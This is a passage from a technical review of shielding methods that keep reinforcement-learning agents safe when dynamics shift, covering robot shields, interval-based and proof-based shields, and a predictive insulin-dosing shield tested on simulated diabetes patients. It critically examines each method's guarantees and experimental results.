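The networks $g_i$, called basis functions, train in advance on 1,000 simulated episodes with varied physics and then stay fixed. Only the coefficients $b_i$ change during deployment. The agent fits them to its recent transitions by least squares:

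$$(b_1, \dots, b_k) = \arg\min_{b} \sum_j \Big\| s_{j+1} - \sum_{i} b_i\, g_i(s_j, a_j) \Big\|^2 .$$

Most of the experiments used three basis functions, so fitting the coefficients requires only a small matrix inversion and no retraining. The policy also receives the coefficients as inputs, so it can learn to drive differently on slippery ground.

Suppose one basis function describes how a car coasts and another describes full braking on a dry road, which removes 0.78 m/s of speed in a tenth of a second. On a wet road, full braking removes only 0.39 m/s in that time, so the fit gives the braking function a coefficient of about 0.5. (Real basis functions rarely have such a clear meaning.) If the car hasn't braked yet, its transitions contain no information about this coefficient. Gentle braking doesn't help much either, because it is possible on both wet and dry roads.

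The encoder extrapolated well in the tests. On 200 episodes with physics outside the training range, its next-state predictions were about as accurate as those of two models that received the true parameters. A transformer, which had to infer the dynamics from 100 transitions, was less stable. A shield that used the transformer earned less reward and violated constraints more often.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

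A predicted position may still be wrong, so the shield needs to know how much distance to keep in reserve. Conformal prediction supplies this margin from past errors. It sorts $n$ of them and uses the one at rank

$$q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the margin $\Gamma$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure probability. With 100 errors and $\delta = 0.02$, $\Gamma$ is the 99th smallest error. The next error is then at most $\Gamma$ with a probability of at least 98%, provided that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The predictor doesn't have to be good, since a bad one simply gets a wide margin. (Other shields apply conformal prediction to errors in perception.)

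A robot's errors are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the threshold as new errors arrive. It applies no margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects its initial errors. In a 1,000-step episode, the robot lacks this protection for the first tenth of the time, when the agent has the least information about the new dynamics.

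At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It measures the distance to the nearest danger. If that distance is larger than a preset value, it executes the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The shield gives each candidate a safety score. For obstacles, this is

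$$\text{score}(a) = \min_i \big\| \hat p_{t+1} - \hat X_{i,t+1} \big\| - d_{\text{safe}} - 2\Gamma_t ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the robot's predicted position, $\hat X_i$ is the predicted position of obstacle $i$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance to keep. The margin counts twice because both positions can be wrong.

5. If any scores are positive, the shield picks at random among the $k$ best of those candidates. If none are, it executes the candidate with the highest score.

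Suppose the safe distance is 0.20 and the margin is 0.03. A candidate with a predicted distance of 0.31 scores 0.05 and passes, while one with 0.24 scores −0.02 and fails. If the encoder predicts badly and the margin grows to 0.10, both fail, but the shield still executes the candidate with a predicted distance of 0.31.

The margin therefore has limited influence, because it lowers every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. A wider margin can rule out weaker candidates, but it can't produce an action more cautious than the best one in the sample. If the task policy almost never brakes hard, the sample may contain no hard braking. Bastani's shield and Recovery RL, by contrast, have a separate safety policy for this situation.

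The check also predicts only one step ahead. A car at 10 m/s moves one metre in a tenth of a second, so the check would detect a collision about a metre before the obstacle. The stopping distance on the wet road is 12.7 m, so the car could not stop in time even with a perfect estimate of friction. Long-term safety depends on what the policy learned in training, although Kwon and colleagues note that a designer can extend the prediction to several steps for complex tasks.

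### How much the guarantee allows

Kwon and colleagues proved a bound on the long-run cost rate:

$$\text{cost rate} \le \delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1 - \delta).$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon$ reflects how often the shield finds no candidate that passes. In those steps, the proof can only bound the cost by its maximum of 1. In all other steps, the chance of a violation is at most $\delta$. Adding the two cases gives $\bar\varepsilon \cdot 1 + (1 - \bar\varepsilon)\,\delta$, which is the same expression.

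The experiments used $\delta = 0.02$, so even if a safe candidate always exists, the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no candidate passes in one step out of ten, the bound rises to $0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.118$, or 118 unsafe steps per episode. Unshielded agents often do better than 0.118. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, had a cost rate below 0.04 in seven of the eight training tasks.

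How a shift can undermine the guarantee depends on when it happens. If a car reaches a patch of ice during an episode, the errors collected on the dry road no longer resemble the next ones. This breaks exchangeability, and the adaptive threshold adjusts only after some bad predictions. If the whole road is icy from the start, the errors come from the new dynamics and remain informative. But basis functions trained on milder conditions may not be able to represent ice. Their errors then widen the margin until few candidates pass, and $\bar\varepsilon$ grows. The designer can't calculate $\bar\varepsilon$ in advance for untested dynamics.

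### Tests of Adaptive Shielding

The main tests used two Safety-Gymnasium robots: Point, which turns and drives forward, and Car, which has two driven wheels. Each had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object and drive in a circle, as four separate tasks. Each training episode scaled physical parameters such as gravity, mass, friction and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the out-of-distribution tests, the factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the four tasks also had two more hazards. On the circle task, damping was only increased, because low damping made the simulator unstable. Each method had three training runs, and each trained policy had 100 test episodes.

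Although the baselines received the true parameters, Adaptive Shielding came close to the best combination of high return and low cost rate on all tasks in the out-of-distribution tests. CPO also kept costs low but had lower returns, while the Lagrangian methods had higher returns but violated the constraints more often. Kwon and colleagues reported these results in a plot without a table of costs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

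The baselines had an advantage in this comparison because they were given information that a real robot would usually lack. But the shield also benefited from extra data, since its encoder had trained on a million additional transitions, compared with the policy's 2 million training steps. The tests also added hazards, so they changed the layout as well as the physics.

Adaptive Shielding combines a shield with a modified training objective that lowers an action's value according to how much it adds to expected future cost. To separate the effects of the two parts, the appendix gives cost rates from the end of training, under physics within the training range. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps with PPO-Lagrangian as the base algorithm.

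| Robot and task | PPO-Lagrangian | With new objective | With objective and shield, 10 candidates | With objective and shield, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.75 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 2.67 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 3.43 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 2.64 |
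| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

The full method usually had a lower cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian, but on the Point robot the new objective achieved most of the reduction without the shield. Adding the shield lowered the cost rate further in only 13 of 32 cases, which covered eight tasks and four sample sizes from 5 to 50 candidates. With RCPO as the base algorithm and 10 candidates, the full method lowered the cost rate in four tasks and raised it in the other four. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

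Kwon and colleagues blame prediction errors and random sampling, since the scores may rank the candidates wrongly. The shield may matter more under unfamiliar physics, where their plot shows the combination performing better than either part alone. Running one frozen policy with and without the shield, as Kwon, Lamp and Feng did for simulated diabetes patients, would settle this.

The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation. The shield ran its full check in about 7% to 29% of steps, and the method added about 5% to 45% to the runtime of an episode. In the first version of the paper, those figures were 6% to 23% and at most 14%.

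In another test, the running robot HalfCheetah had to stay under a speed limit while 14 parameters varied, including the lengths of its body parts. The method balanced reward and cost better than RCPO, which again received the parameters' true values. All the tests ran in simulation.

### Guaranteeing safety for every model that fits the data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps every model compatible with the data, whereas Adaptive Shielding makes one prediction and adds a margin. Robust Shielding builds on the logical shields of Alshiekh and colleagues but doesn't require the designer to know the dynamics. Instead, the designer needs a finite set of safety-relevant states and a simulator in which to sample every action in every state many times.

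For each possible transition, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability estimated from counts. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains all next-state distributions whose probabilities lie inside their intervals. For 95% confidence that every interval contains the true probability, each interval needs a much higher confidence level. With 400 transitions, for example, splitting the permitted 5% error evenly means each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.99%.

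As in a robust constrained decision process, an adversary then chooses the most harmful distribution in each set. The lowest violation probability that the agent can still guarantee from state $s$ is

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[\beta(s')\big],$$

with $\beta = 1$ in states that violate the specification. The adversary is only a device for the calculation. The real environment has fixed probabilities, and if they lie in the set, the real risk can't exceed the calculated one.

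For example, a robot can cross an icy bridge or take a completely safe detour. Its probability of falling must not exceed 15%, and one in ten crossings fails in the samples. The table uses a 95% interval for this single transition.

| Sampled crossings | Falls | Interval for the fall probability | How often the shield lets the robot choose the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | At most 34% of the time |
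| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | At most 85% of the time |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | Always |

With 10 samples, the worst-case fall probability is 44.5%, so the robot may choose the bridge only 34% of the time to stay within the accepted risk of 15% ($0.34 \times 0.445 \approx 0.15$). A shield that used only the best estimate of 10% would always allow the bridge, even with so few samples. If the true fall probability were 30%, that shield would permit twice the accepted risk.

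The shield also tracks the agent's remaining violation budget, which starts at 15% in this example. After 1,000 samples, the robot may cross the bridge, but the worst-case risk of 12% uses most of the budget. If it arrives safely, the remaining budget $v$ must satisfy $0.12 + 0.88\,v \le 0.15$, so $v$ can be at most about 3.4%. The robot may therefore cross a second bridge of the same kind only about 28% of the time.

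*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that such a shield is "sound and optimal". Sound means that every policy the shield permits meets the safety requirement under all the dynamics in the uncertainty set, and optimal means that the shield permits every such policy. Optimality holds only approximately when $\beta is calculated approximately, and it needs an extra condition if the shield works on a simplified version of the states. It is also relative to the uncertainty set. With few data, the set contains many harmful models, so the best permitted policy may collect little reward. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield permits almost every policy that is safe under the true dynamics.

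Experiments with a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, showed this loosening. With the fewest samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the requirement, and no shield could be built. With more samples, the robust shields met the safety threshold and their reward approached that of a shield with the exact model. Shields that used the best estimate often earned more at first but frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 18%, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than these experiments.

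A separate difficulty is that a transition missing from the data might still be possible. A robot might fall on its next crossing even if it never fell in the first 1,000. The method therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability that every possible transition meets or exceeds.

These experiments didn't include a dynamics shift, and the proof assumes that the samples come from the environment in which the agent will act. If they don't, more data can make the shield less safe. Suppose the robot falls in 10% of crossings when the bridge is dry and 17% when it rains, but the designer samples only the dry bridge. After 100 samples, the interval happens to include 17%. After 1,000, it doesn't, and the shield always permits crossing, even though crossing in the rain breaks the 15% limit.

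A designer who expects rain can sample both dry and rainy conditions and use intervals wide enough to cover them, since the proof holds for any uncertainty set of this form. The shield would then allow the bridge at most 88% of the time, even on dry days.

### Starting with wide bounds and tightening them

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a guarantee for many possible dynamics with estimation during deployment. An expert writes down the equations of motion, leaving some quantities unknown, and proves that the shield is safe for any values within given bounds. Software checks this proof. During deployment, the shield uses measurements to tighten the bounds, and the proof remains valid.

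One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$. The driver commands an acceleration $u$, but the train's real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. With full braking at a commanded rate $B$, the train slows by at least $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$, where $\underline\theta$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. At position $x$ and speed $v$, the train is safe if

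$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e .$$

The shield permits an acceleration only if this condition will still hold at the end of the control cycle. Otherwise it brakes.

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s with $B = 1$ m/s². If the initial bounds are $\underline\theta = 0.5$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s² and the shield reserves 500 m for braking. Once measurements have tightened the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate is 0.85 m/s² and the shield reserves only about 235 m.

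Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system starts with a safety budget, typically a total failure probability of about $10^{-6}$, and every update uses part of it. If one update uses a tenth of this budget and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², a bound based on a single measurement needs a margin of 1.04 m/s². Averaging 100 independent measurements cuts the margin to 0.10 m/s². When too little budget remains, the shield skips the update and keeps the old bounds.

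A learned policy may select which measurements to take within the budget and set their weights, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the favorable ones. It also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

In a second example, the dynamics vary from place to place because the train runs on a track of unknown slope. The expert knows the smallest and largest effects the slope can have on the train's motion, and how quickly the effect can change with distance. The shield starts with the largest effect as its bound. A measurement then gives a tight bound nearby and a looser one further along the track. This covers gradual changes during a journey, but an abrupt one, such as a patch of ice, would violate the assumed limit on how quickly the effect changes.

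The proof can't cover errors in the equations themselves. If the brakes fade as they heat up, $\theta$ is no longer a constant, and bounds measured with cold brakes will be too optimistic. The expert also has to know the distribution of the sensor noise. Feng and colleagues' method therefore needs much more human knowledge than Adaptive Shielding, but its permitted failure probability is far smaller.

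### Replanning around a shield

A shield can keep an agent safe under a shift but leave it unable to do its task. If someone moves an obstacle into a robot's usual path, the task policy keeps proposing the blocked route and the shield keeps rejecting it. The robot may move back and forth without reaching its goal.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem in grid worlds. The Dyna-Q algorithm learns a table of action values from both real and simulated steps. The shield calculates which states the robot could reach over the next $N$ steps under its current policy. If any of them is unsafe, it copies the nearby part of the table and simulates many steps with the shield active, so that the copied values reflect the detours the shield will force. The robot then takes the best action according to these values, unless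 a final check finds that action unsafe and replaces it.

This replaces retraining, which might need many episodes. Jin and colleagues report that even short horizons can be enough to find the best path and that the method handles differences between simulation and reality without further training.

The robustness here mainly concerns reward. Safety comes from a fallback controller and a separate model that lists every possible result of each action, and the designer has to supply both. The proof guarantees that the robot never violates a constraint if it starts in a state the controller can handle. During deployment, the robot updates its planning model with the transitions it observes, but not the safety model. If a floor becomes slippery and the robot slides two cells where the safety model allows only one, the guarantee no longer applies.

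### What each shield needs and how it fails

| Shield | What the designer provides | What the shield learns during deployment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Shielding (Kwon and colleagues) | Simulated data with varied physics and a known measure of distance to danger | The encoder's coefficients and the size of its errors | The physics changes suddenly, or the policy proposes no safe action |
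| Robust Shielding | A finite set of states and many samples of every action | Nothing | The real probabilities lie outside the intervals |
| Parametric safety proofs (Feng and colleagues) | Equations, initial bounds, a noise distribution and a proof | Tighter bounds on the unknown quantities | The real system doesn't follow the equations |
| Dyna-Q predictive shield (Jin and colleagues) | A list of all possible transitions and a fallback controller | A better planning model | A transition missing from the list occurs |

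Suppose the designer of the braking car's shield knows only that friction lies between 0.4 and 0.8. At 10 m/s, a shield that covers the whole range always reserves 12.7 m for braking. A parametric shield also starts at 12.7 m but approaches 6.4 m once hard braking has shown that the road is dry. Both are safe before the car first brakes. Adaptive Shielding does not start from a worst-case bound, so its first predictions depend on how well the basis functions fit the few transitions observed so far.

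The ranking of the shields changes if it starts to rain after the parametric shield has tightened its bounds. That shield assumes friction is constant, so its bounds can only tighten, and it would keep reserving 6.4 m when the car needs 12.7 m. Adaptive Shielding could re-estimate friction as soon as the car brakes on the wet road, but by then the obstacle may be too close. The shield that always reserves 12.7 m would still be safe, but it would brake too early on every dry day.

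## Eight safe-RL algorithms with and without a shield on simulated diabetes patients

In the diabetes study that introduced the safety generalization gap, Kwon and colleagues varied only the shield. They trained policies with eight constrained algorithms, froze them, and ran each one with and without a shield on new simulated patients. The tests of Adaptive Shielding changed both the shield and the training objective, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

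A person with diabetes makes too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, or responds to it too weakly. Glucose that stays high for years damages the nerves, eyes and kidneys. Injecting too much insulin causes low glucose, or hypoglycemia, which is more dangerous in the short run. Insulin takes time to work, so a second dose given before the first has taken full effect can push glucose too low.

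### One training patient and nine new ones

The simulator builds on the UVA/Padova equations, a standard model of how the body absorbs food and insulin. It simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults in three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Simulated patients with type 1 make no insulin, while those with type 2 still make some but respond to it weakly.

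This gives nine combinations of age group and setting. In each, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on patient 1 only, in one-day episodes, then tested the frozen policy on patients 2 to 10 for seven days. They repeated the training three times. Each policy trained for 5 million five-minute steps, or about 47 years of simulated time.

At each step the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, an intake of carbohydrates, or both. If the patient has a pump, it also delivers background insulin that the agent doesn't control. The agent receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. They don't include the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates, so a new patient changes the dynamics in ways the agent can't observe directly.

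Even the unshielded policies had some protection, because the simulator blocks certain recommendations. It blocks insulin when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and most meals when the reading is above 200 mg/dL, and it enforces an hour between doses. Any benefit of the shield is in addition to the protection from these rules.

### Three measures of glucose control

Time in Range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It treats 69 and 40 mg/dL alike, although 40 is far more dangerous. The Risk Index takes severity into account by averaging

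$$r = 10\, f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)$$

over all glucose values $G$. The risk $r$ is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. Outside the range it rises faster on the low side, so 50 mg/dL scores the same as 250, about 22.5.

The coefficient of variation measures how much glucose swings, and is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. *How to Measure Glycemic Variability?* explains that the same swing gives a higher coefficient when average glucose is lower. For example, a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL is 25% of a mean of 160 mg/dL but 36% of a mean of 110 mg/dL.

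For comparison, the American Diabetes Association's goals for most adults are a Time in Range above 70%, less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL, less than 1% below 54 mg/dL, and a coefficient of variation of at most 36% (*Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, 2024).

### The gap without a shield

The safety generalization gap appeared in every algorithm except PCPO, which had already failed in training.

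| Algorithm | Time in Range, training patients | Time in Range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk Index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
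| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

The losses of 8.4 to 12.7 points mean two to three more hours per day outside the healthy range. Kwon and colleagues give a Time in Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5 as examples of safe control. On average, the seven algorithms with a gap met both standards on the training patients but neither on the unseen patients. They stayed above the 70% goal for Time in Range, but an average of 75% can include patients well below that goal.

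The training patients' scores also come from seven-day tests, so the longer episodes don't explain the difference. Some of it could be because patients 2 to 10 are harder to treat than patient 1. Training a separate policy on each of them would show how well any policy can do for that patient.

In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning "needs test-time safety checks". Their results support this for policies trained on a single patient, an extreme case they chose because patient data are often scarce. But a designer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients, as in domain randomization. The study has no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gap broader training would remove.

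### A shield that forecasts glucose

The shield predicts the patient's glucose for the next two hours under each action it considers. Its predictor combines several learned glucose curves, much as the function encoder in Adaptive Shielding combines basis functions. A neural network first summarizes the patient's recent glucose, insulin and meals. Other networks describe how this summary changes over time, and a numerical solver uses them to compute the curves. The predictor then weights the curves to fit the patient's past data, again without retraining any network.

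What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it strongly favors a rescue meal, for example 15 grams of carbohydrates, and penalizes all insulin doses. This emergency rule uses no forecast.
- **From 60 to 80 mg/dL**, it makes no forecast checks. Small errors in this band had caused repeated, unnecessary rescue meals.
- **At 80 mg/dL or above**, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the result. It penalizes a pair if predicted glucose falls below 80 at any point in the next two hours, or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.

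The appendix adds another rule that needs no forecast. When blood glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the shield penalizes every insulin dose above the two lowest levels.

A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. The shield adds a number $M(s,a)$ to the logarithm of each action's probability and rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)} .$$

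For unsafe actions, Kwon and colleagues set $M$ to −5, −10 or −15, choosing the value for each algorithm on separate validation data. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe alternative 10%. A penalty of −5 cuts the probability of the dangerous dose to 5.7%, and −10 cuts it to 0.04%. If the dangerous dose starts at a probability of 99.9%, however, it is still at 87% after a penalty of −5 and 4.3% after −10.

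### The safety theorem and what it leaves out

Kwon and colleagues proved a guarantee against low glucose. It assumes that the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than a margin $e$ at any time in the forecast period $H$:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau \in [t,\,t+H]} \big(\hat G_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\big) \le e\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

If the shield's lower threshold is $70 + e$, then every action it permits satisfies

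$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\tau \in [t,\,t+H]} G_\tau(a) \ge 70\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

With a threshold of 80 and a margin of 10, the shield permits an action only if predicted glucose stays at or above 80. If the prediction is at most 10 too high, true glucose stays at or above 70. The proof for high glucose is similar.

The theorem covers only actions that pass a forecast check, which leaves out several dangerous situations. A patient whose glucose is at 75 mg/dL and falling is about to become hypoglycemic, but the shield makes no forecasts there. The agent can still draw a penalized action. In the example where the dangerous dose has a probability of 5.7%, an agent that stays in the same situation for an hour draws 12 times and has about an even chance of recommending that dose at least once. Because the shield forecasts the effects of only the policy's most likely doses, penalizing all of them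 shifts probability to doses it hasn't checked.

The guarantee is also weaker over a week than for a single decision. A week contains 2,016 decisions, and with $\alpha = 1\%$, the theorem would still allow about 20 of them, on average, to lead to low glucose within two hours.

The hardest assumption to defend is the reliability of the predictor, because a new patient is exactly the kind of change that could make it unreliable. Kwon and colleagues set the margin to 10 mg/dL, about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 on held-out data. Its average error on the unseen patients was much larger in most groups:

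| Average forecast error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

The theorem requires the largest overestimate in two hours to stay within the margin, but in five of the nine groups even the average error exceeds it. These averages don't give the value of $\alpha$ because they include underestimates, which don't threaten the guarantee against low glucose. Still, an $\alpha$ close to zero is implausible for children with type 1 diabetes.

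Fitting the weights to each patient lowered the error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights for each type of diabetes. However, the fixed weights were averages over the test patients, so they contained information that a designer wouldn't have in advance. Fixed weights from the training patients might have done worse, which would make the benefit of fitting larger.

### Gains from the shield

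Despite these gaps in the theory, the shield raised Time in Range in 22 of 24 combinations of algorithm and setting. The table shows the change in percentage points on unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
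| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |
| Average | +4.50 | +7.78 | +4.38 |

In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues report gains of 13% to 14% for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but these come from type 2 diabetes with a pump, the most favorable of the three settings. Averaged over all three, PPO-Lagrangian gained about 9 points and CPO about 8. For type 1, they report an average gain of 6.08 points, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. The average for all eight, including CUP and PCPO, which didn't improve, is 4.5 points.

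Some of these figures are uncertain. With the shield, RCPO's Time in Range in type 2 with a pump was 84.3%, but the standard deviation across training runs was 10.5 points, almost as large as the gain. CRPO's result without a pump has a standard deviation of zero on every measure, which would be odd for three independent runs, so it may come from only one.

Excluding PCPO, the algorithms gained about 6 points on average with the shield, compared with the 10 they had lost on unseen patients. Kwon and colleagues report shielded results only for unseen patients, and the shield might have helped the training patients too, so it may not have narrowed the gap between the two groups by the full 6 points. With the shield, CPO reached 95% on unseen type 2 patients with a pump, well above the 87% it averaged on its training patients across all settings. The shield probably improves mediocre dosing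 in general as well as correcting for unfamiliar patients.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield helped more in type 2 because the base policies generalized less well there. Their figures don't support this for CPO, whose Time in Range without a shield was almost the same in type 1 (80.8%) and in type 2 with a pump (81.5%).

Without a pump, three algorithms had larger glucose swings with the shield. The coefficient of variation rose by 4.4 points for PPO-Lagrangian, 5.0 for RCPO and 5.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Only TRPO-Lagrangian ended above the 36% goal, at 36.4%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the swings to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly. The event counts fit this explanation, since all three algorithms had fewer low-glucose events with the shield but more high-glucose ones. For TRPO-Lagrangian, low events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% and high events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

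### Why fixed rules often did harm

Kwon and colleagues also tested a rule-based shield modeled on safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It makes no forecasts and applies three rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue meal and blocks insulin.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks insulin.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a dose of insulin, unless at least 2 units from earlier doses are still active.

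This shield lowered Time in Range in 18 of the 24 combinations and raised the Risk Index in 23. The type 1 results for two algorithms show the trade-off. (They come from the appendix, whose figures differ from the main results by one or two points.)

| Algorithm and shield | Time in Range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
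| CPO, rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The rules react to current glucose and ignore most of what will soon change it. Suppose a patient's glucose is 95 and falling shortly before a meal. The shield blocks the insulin needed for the meal, and glucose climbs past 250. The shield then forces a correction dose, which can overshoot and cause low glucose, and the rescue meal that follows starts another rise. A forecast that includes the coming meal can prevent the shield from blocking the mealtime insulin.

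The rule-based shield was nevertheless better at preventing low glucose, the more urgent danger, leaving fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in 21 of 24 combinations. The predictive shield reduced these events in all 24, usually without causing much high glucose. Its Risk Index was lower than the rule-based shield's in 23 combinations, even though that index penalizes lows more steeply than highs. The event percentages don't add up to 100% with Time in Range, so it isn't safe to read them as shares of time or compare them with the 4% goal.

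Kwon and colleagues also gave the predictive shield an advantage by choosing its penalty separately for each algorithm while keeping the rules fixed. The comparison is therefore evidence only against these particular rules. A smaller rescue meal or a different cutoff might have done less harm.

The rule-based shield can do better than the predictive shield when the base policy is very poor. PCPO without a pump had a Time in Range of 43.0% with no shield, 45.4% with the predictive shield and 47.3% with the rules, which is still dangerously poor control. The predictive shield, like Adaptive Shielding, can do little if the policy almost never proposes a sensible action, whereas the rules can override the policy. Kwon and colleagues name CUP as a second such case, but in their detailed tables the predictive shield gave CUP the higher Time in Range in all three settings. PCPO without a pump was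 the only case where the rules gave the higher Time in Range.

### Forecasts, emergency rule or dose limit

The predictive shield combines forecasts with two rules that don't need them, an emergency rule for glucose below 60 mg/dL and a limit on insulin doses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A patient with reasonable control spends most of the day in that second range, and smaller doses alone could prevent many lows. Measuring what the forecasts add would require running the same shield without them, and Kwon and colleagues don't report this test. In their ablations, they vary the number of learned curves, the forecast period and the fitting to each patient, but measure only forecast error. Comparing the predictive shield with the rule-based one doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts either, because the rule-based shield has different thresholds and forces insulin at high glucose.

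Indirect evidence is mixed on whether the forecasts were responsible for most of the gain. If they were, the shield should help most where the forecasts are most accurate. Forecasts were more accurate in type 2 with a pump than in type 1, and the gains were larger too. But forecasts were about as accurate in type 2 without a pump as with one, and the average gain there was the smallest of the three settings.

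The forecasts account for most of the computing time. The predictive shield made the tests 33 to 41 times slower than without a shield, while the rules made them about three times slower for most algorithms. The slowdown matters much less here than it would on a robot, because decisions are five minutes apart.

In a further test, where simulated patients could ignore recommendations, the predictive shield still raised Time in Range for all eight algorithms when patients followed only half of them, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. Kwon and colleagues tried four penalties for each algorithm and reported the best one, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. Even with full compliance, the two highlighted algorithms gained less in this test than in the main results, with PPO-Lagrangian gaining 5.6 points and CPO 3.5.

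All of these patients also ate on a schedule that the policy and the predictor received in advance. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Neither the shield's fitted weights nor its 10 mg/dL margin covers the disturbance from a meal that a real patient doesn't announce.

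## Changed dynamics: learned safety policies in simulation and on robots

The diabetes shield could do little when the task policy almost never proposed a sensible action. A separate safety policy chooses its own actions, but when the dynamics change, it helps only if safe behavior transfers to the new dynamics better than task performance does.

### Switching to a protective policy

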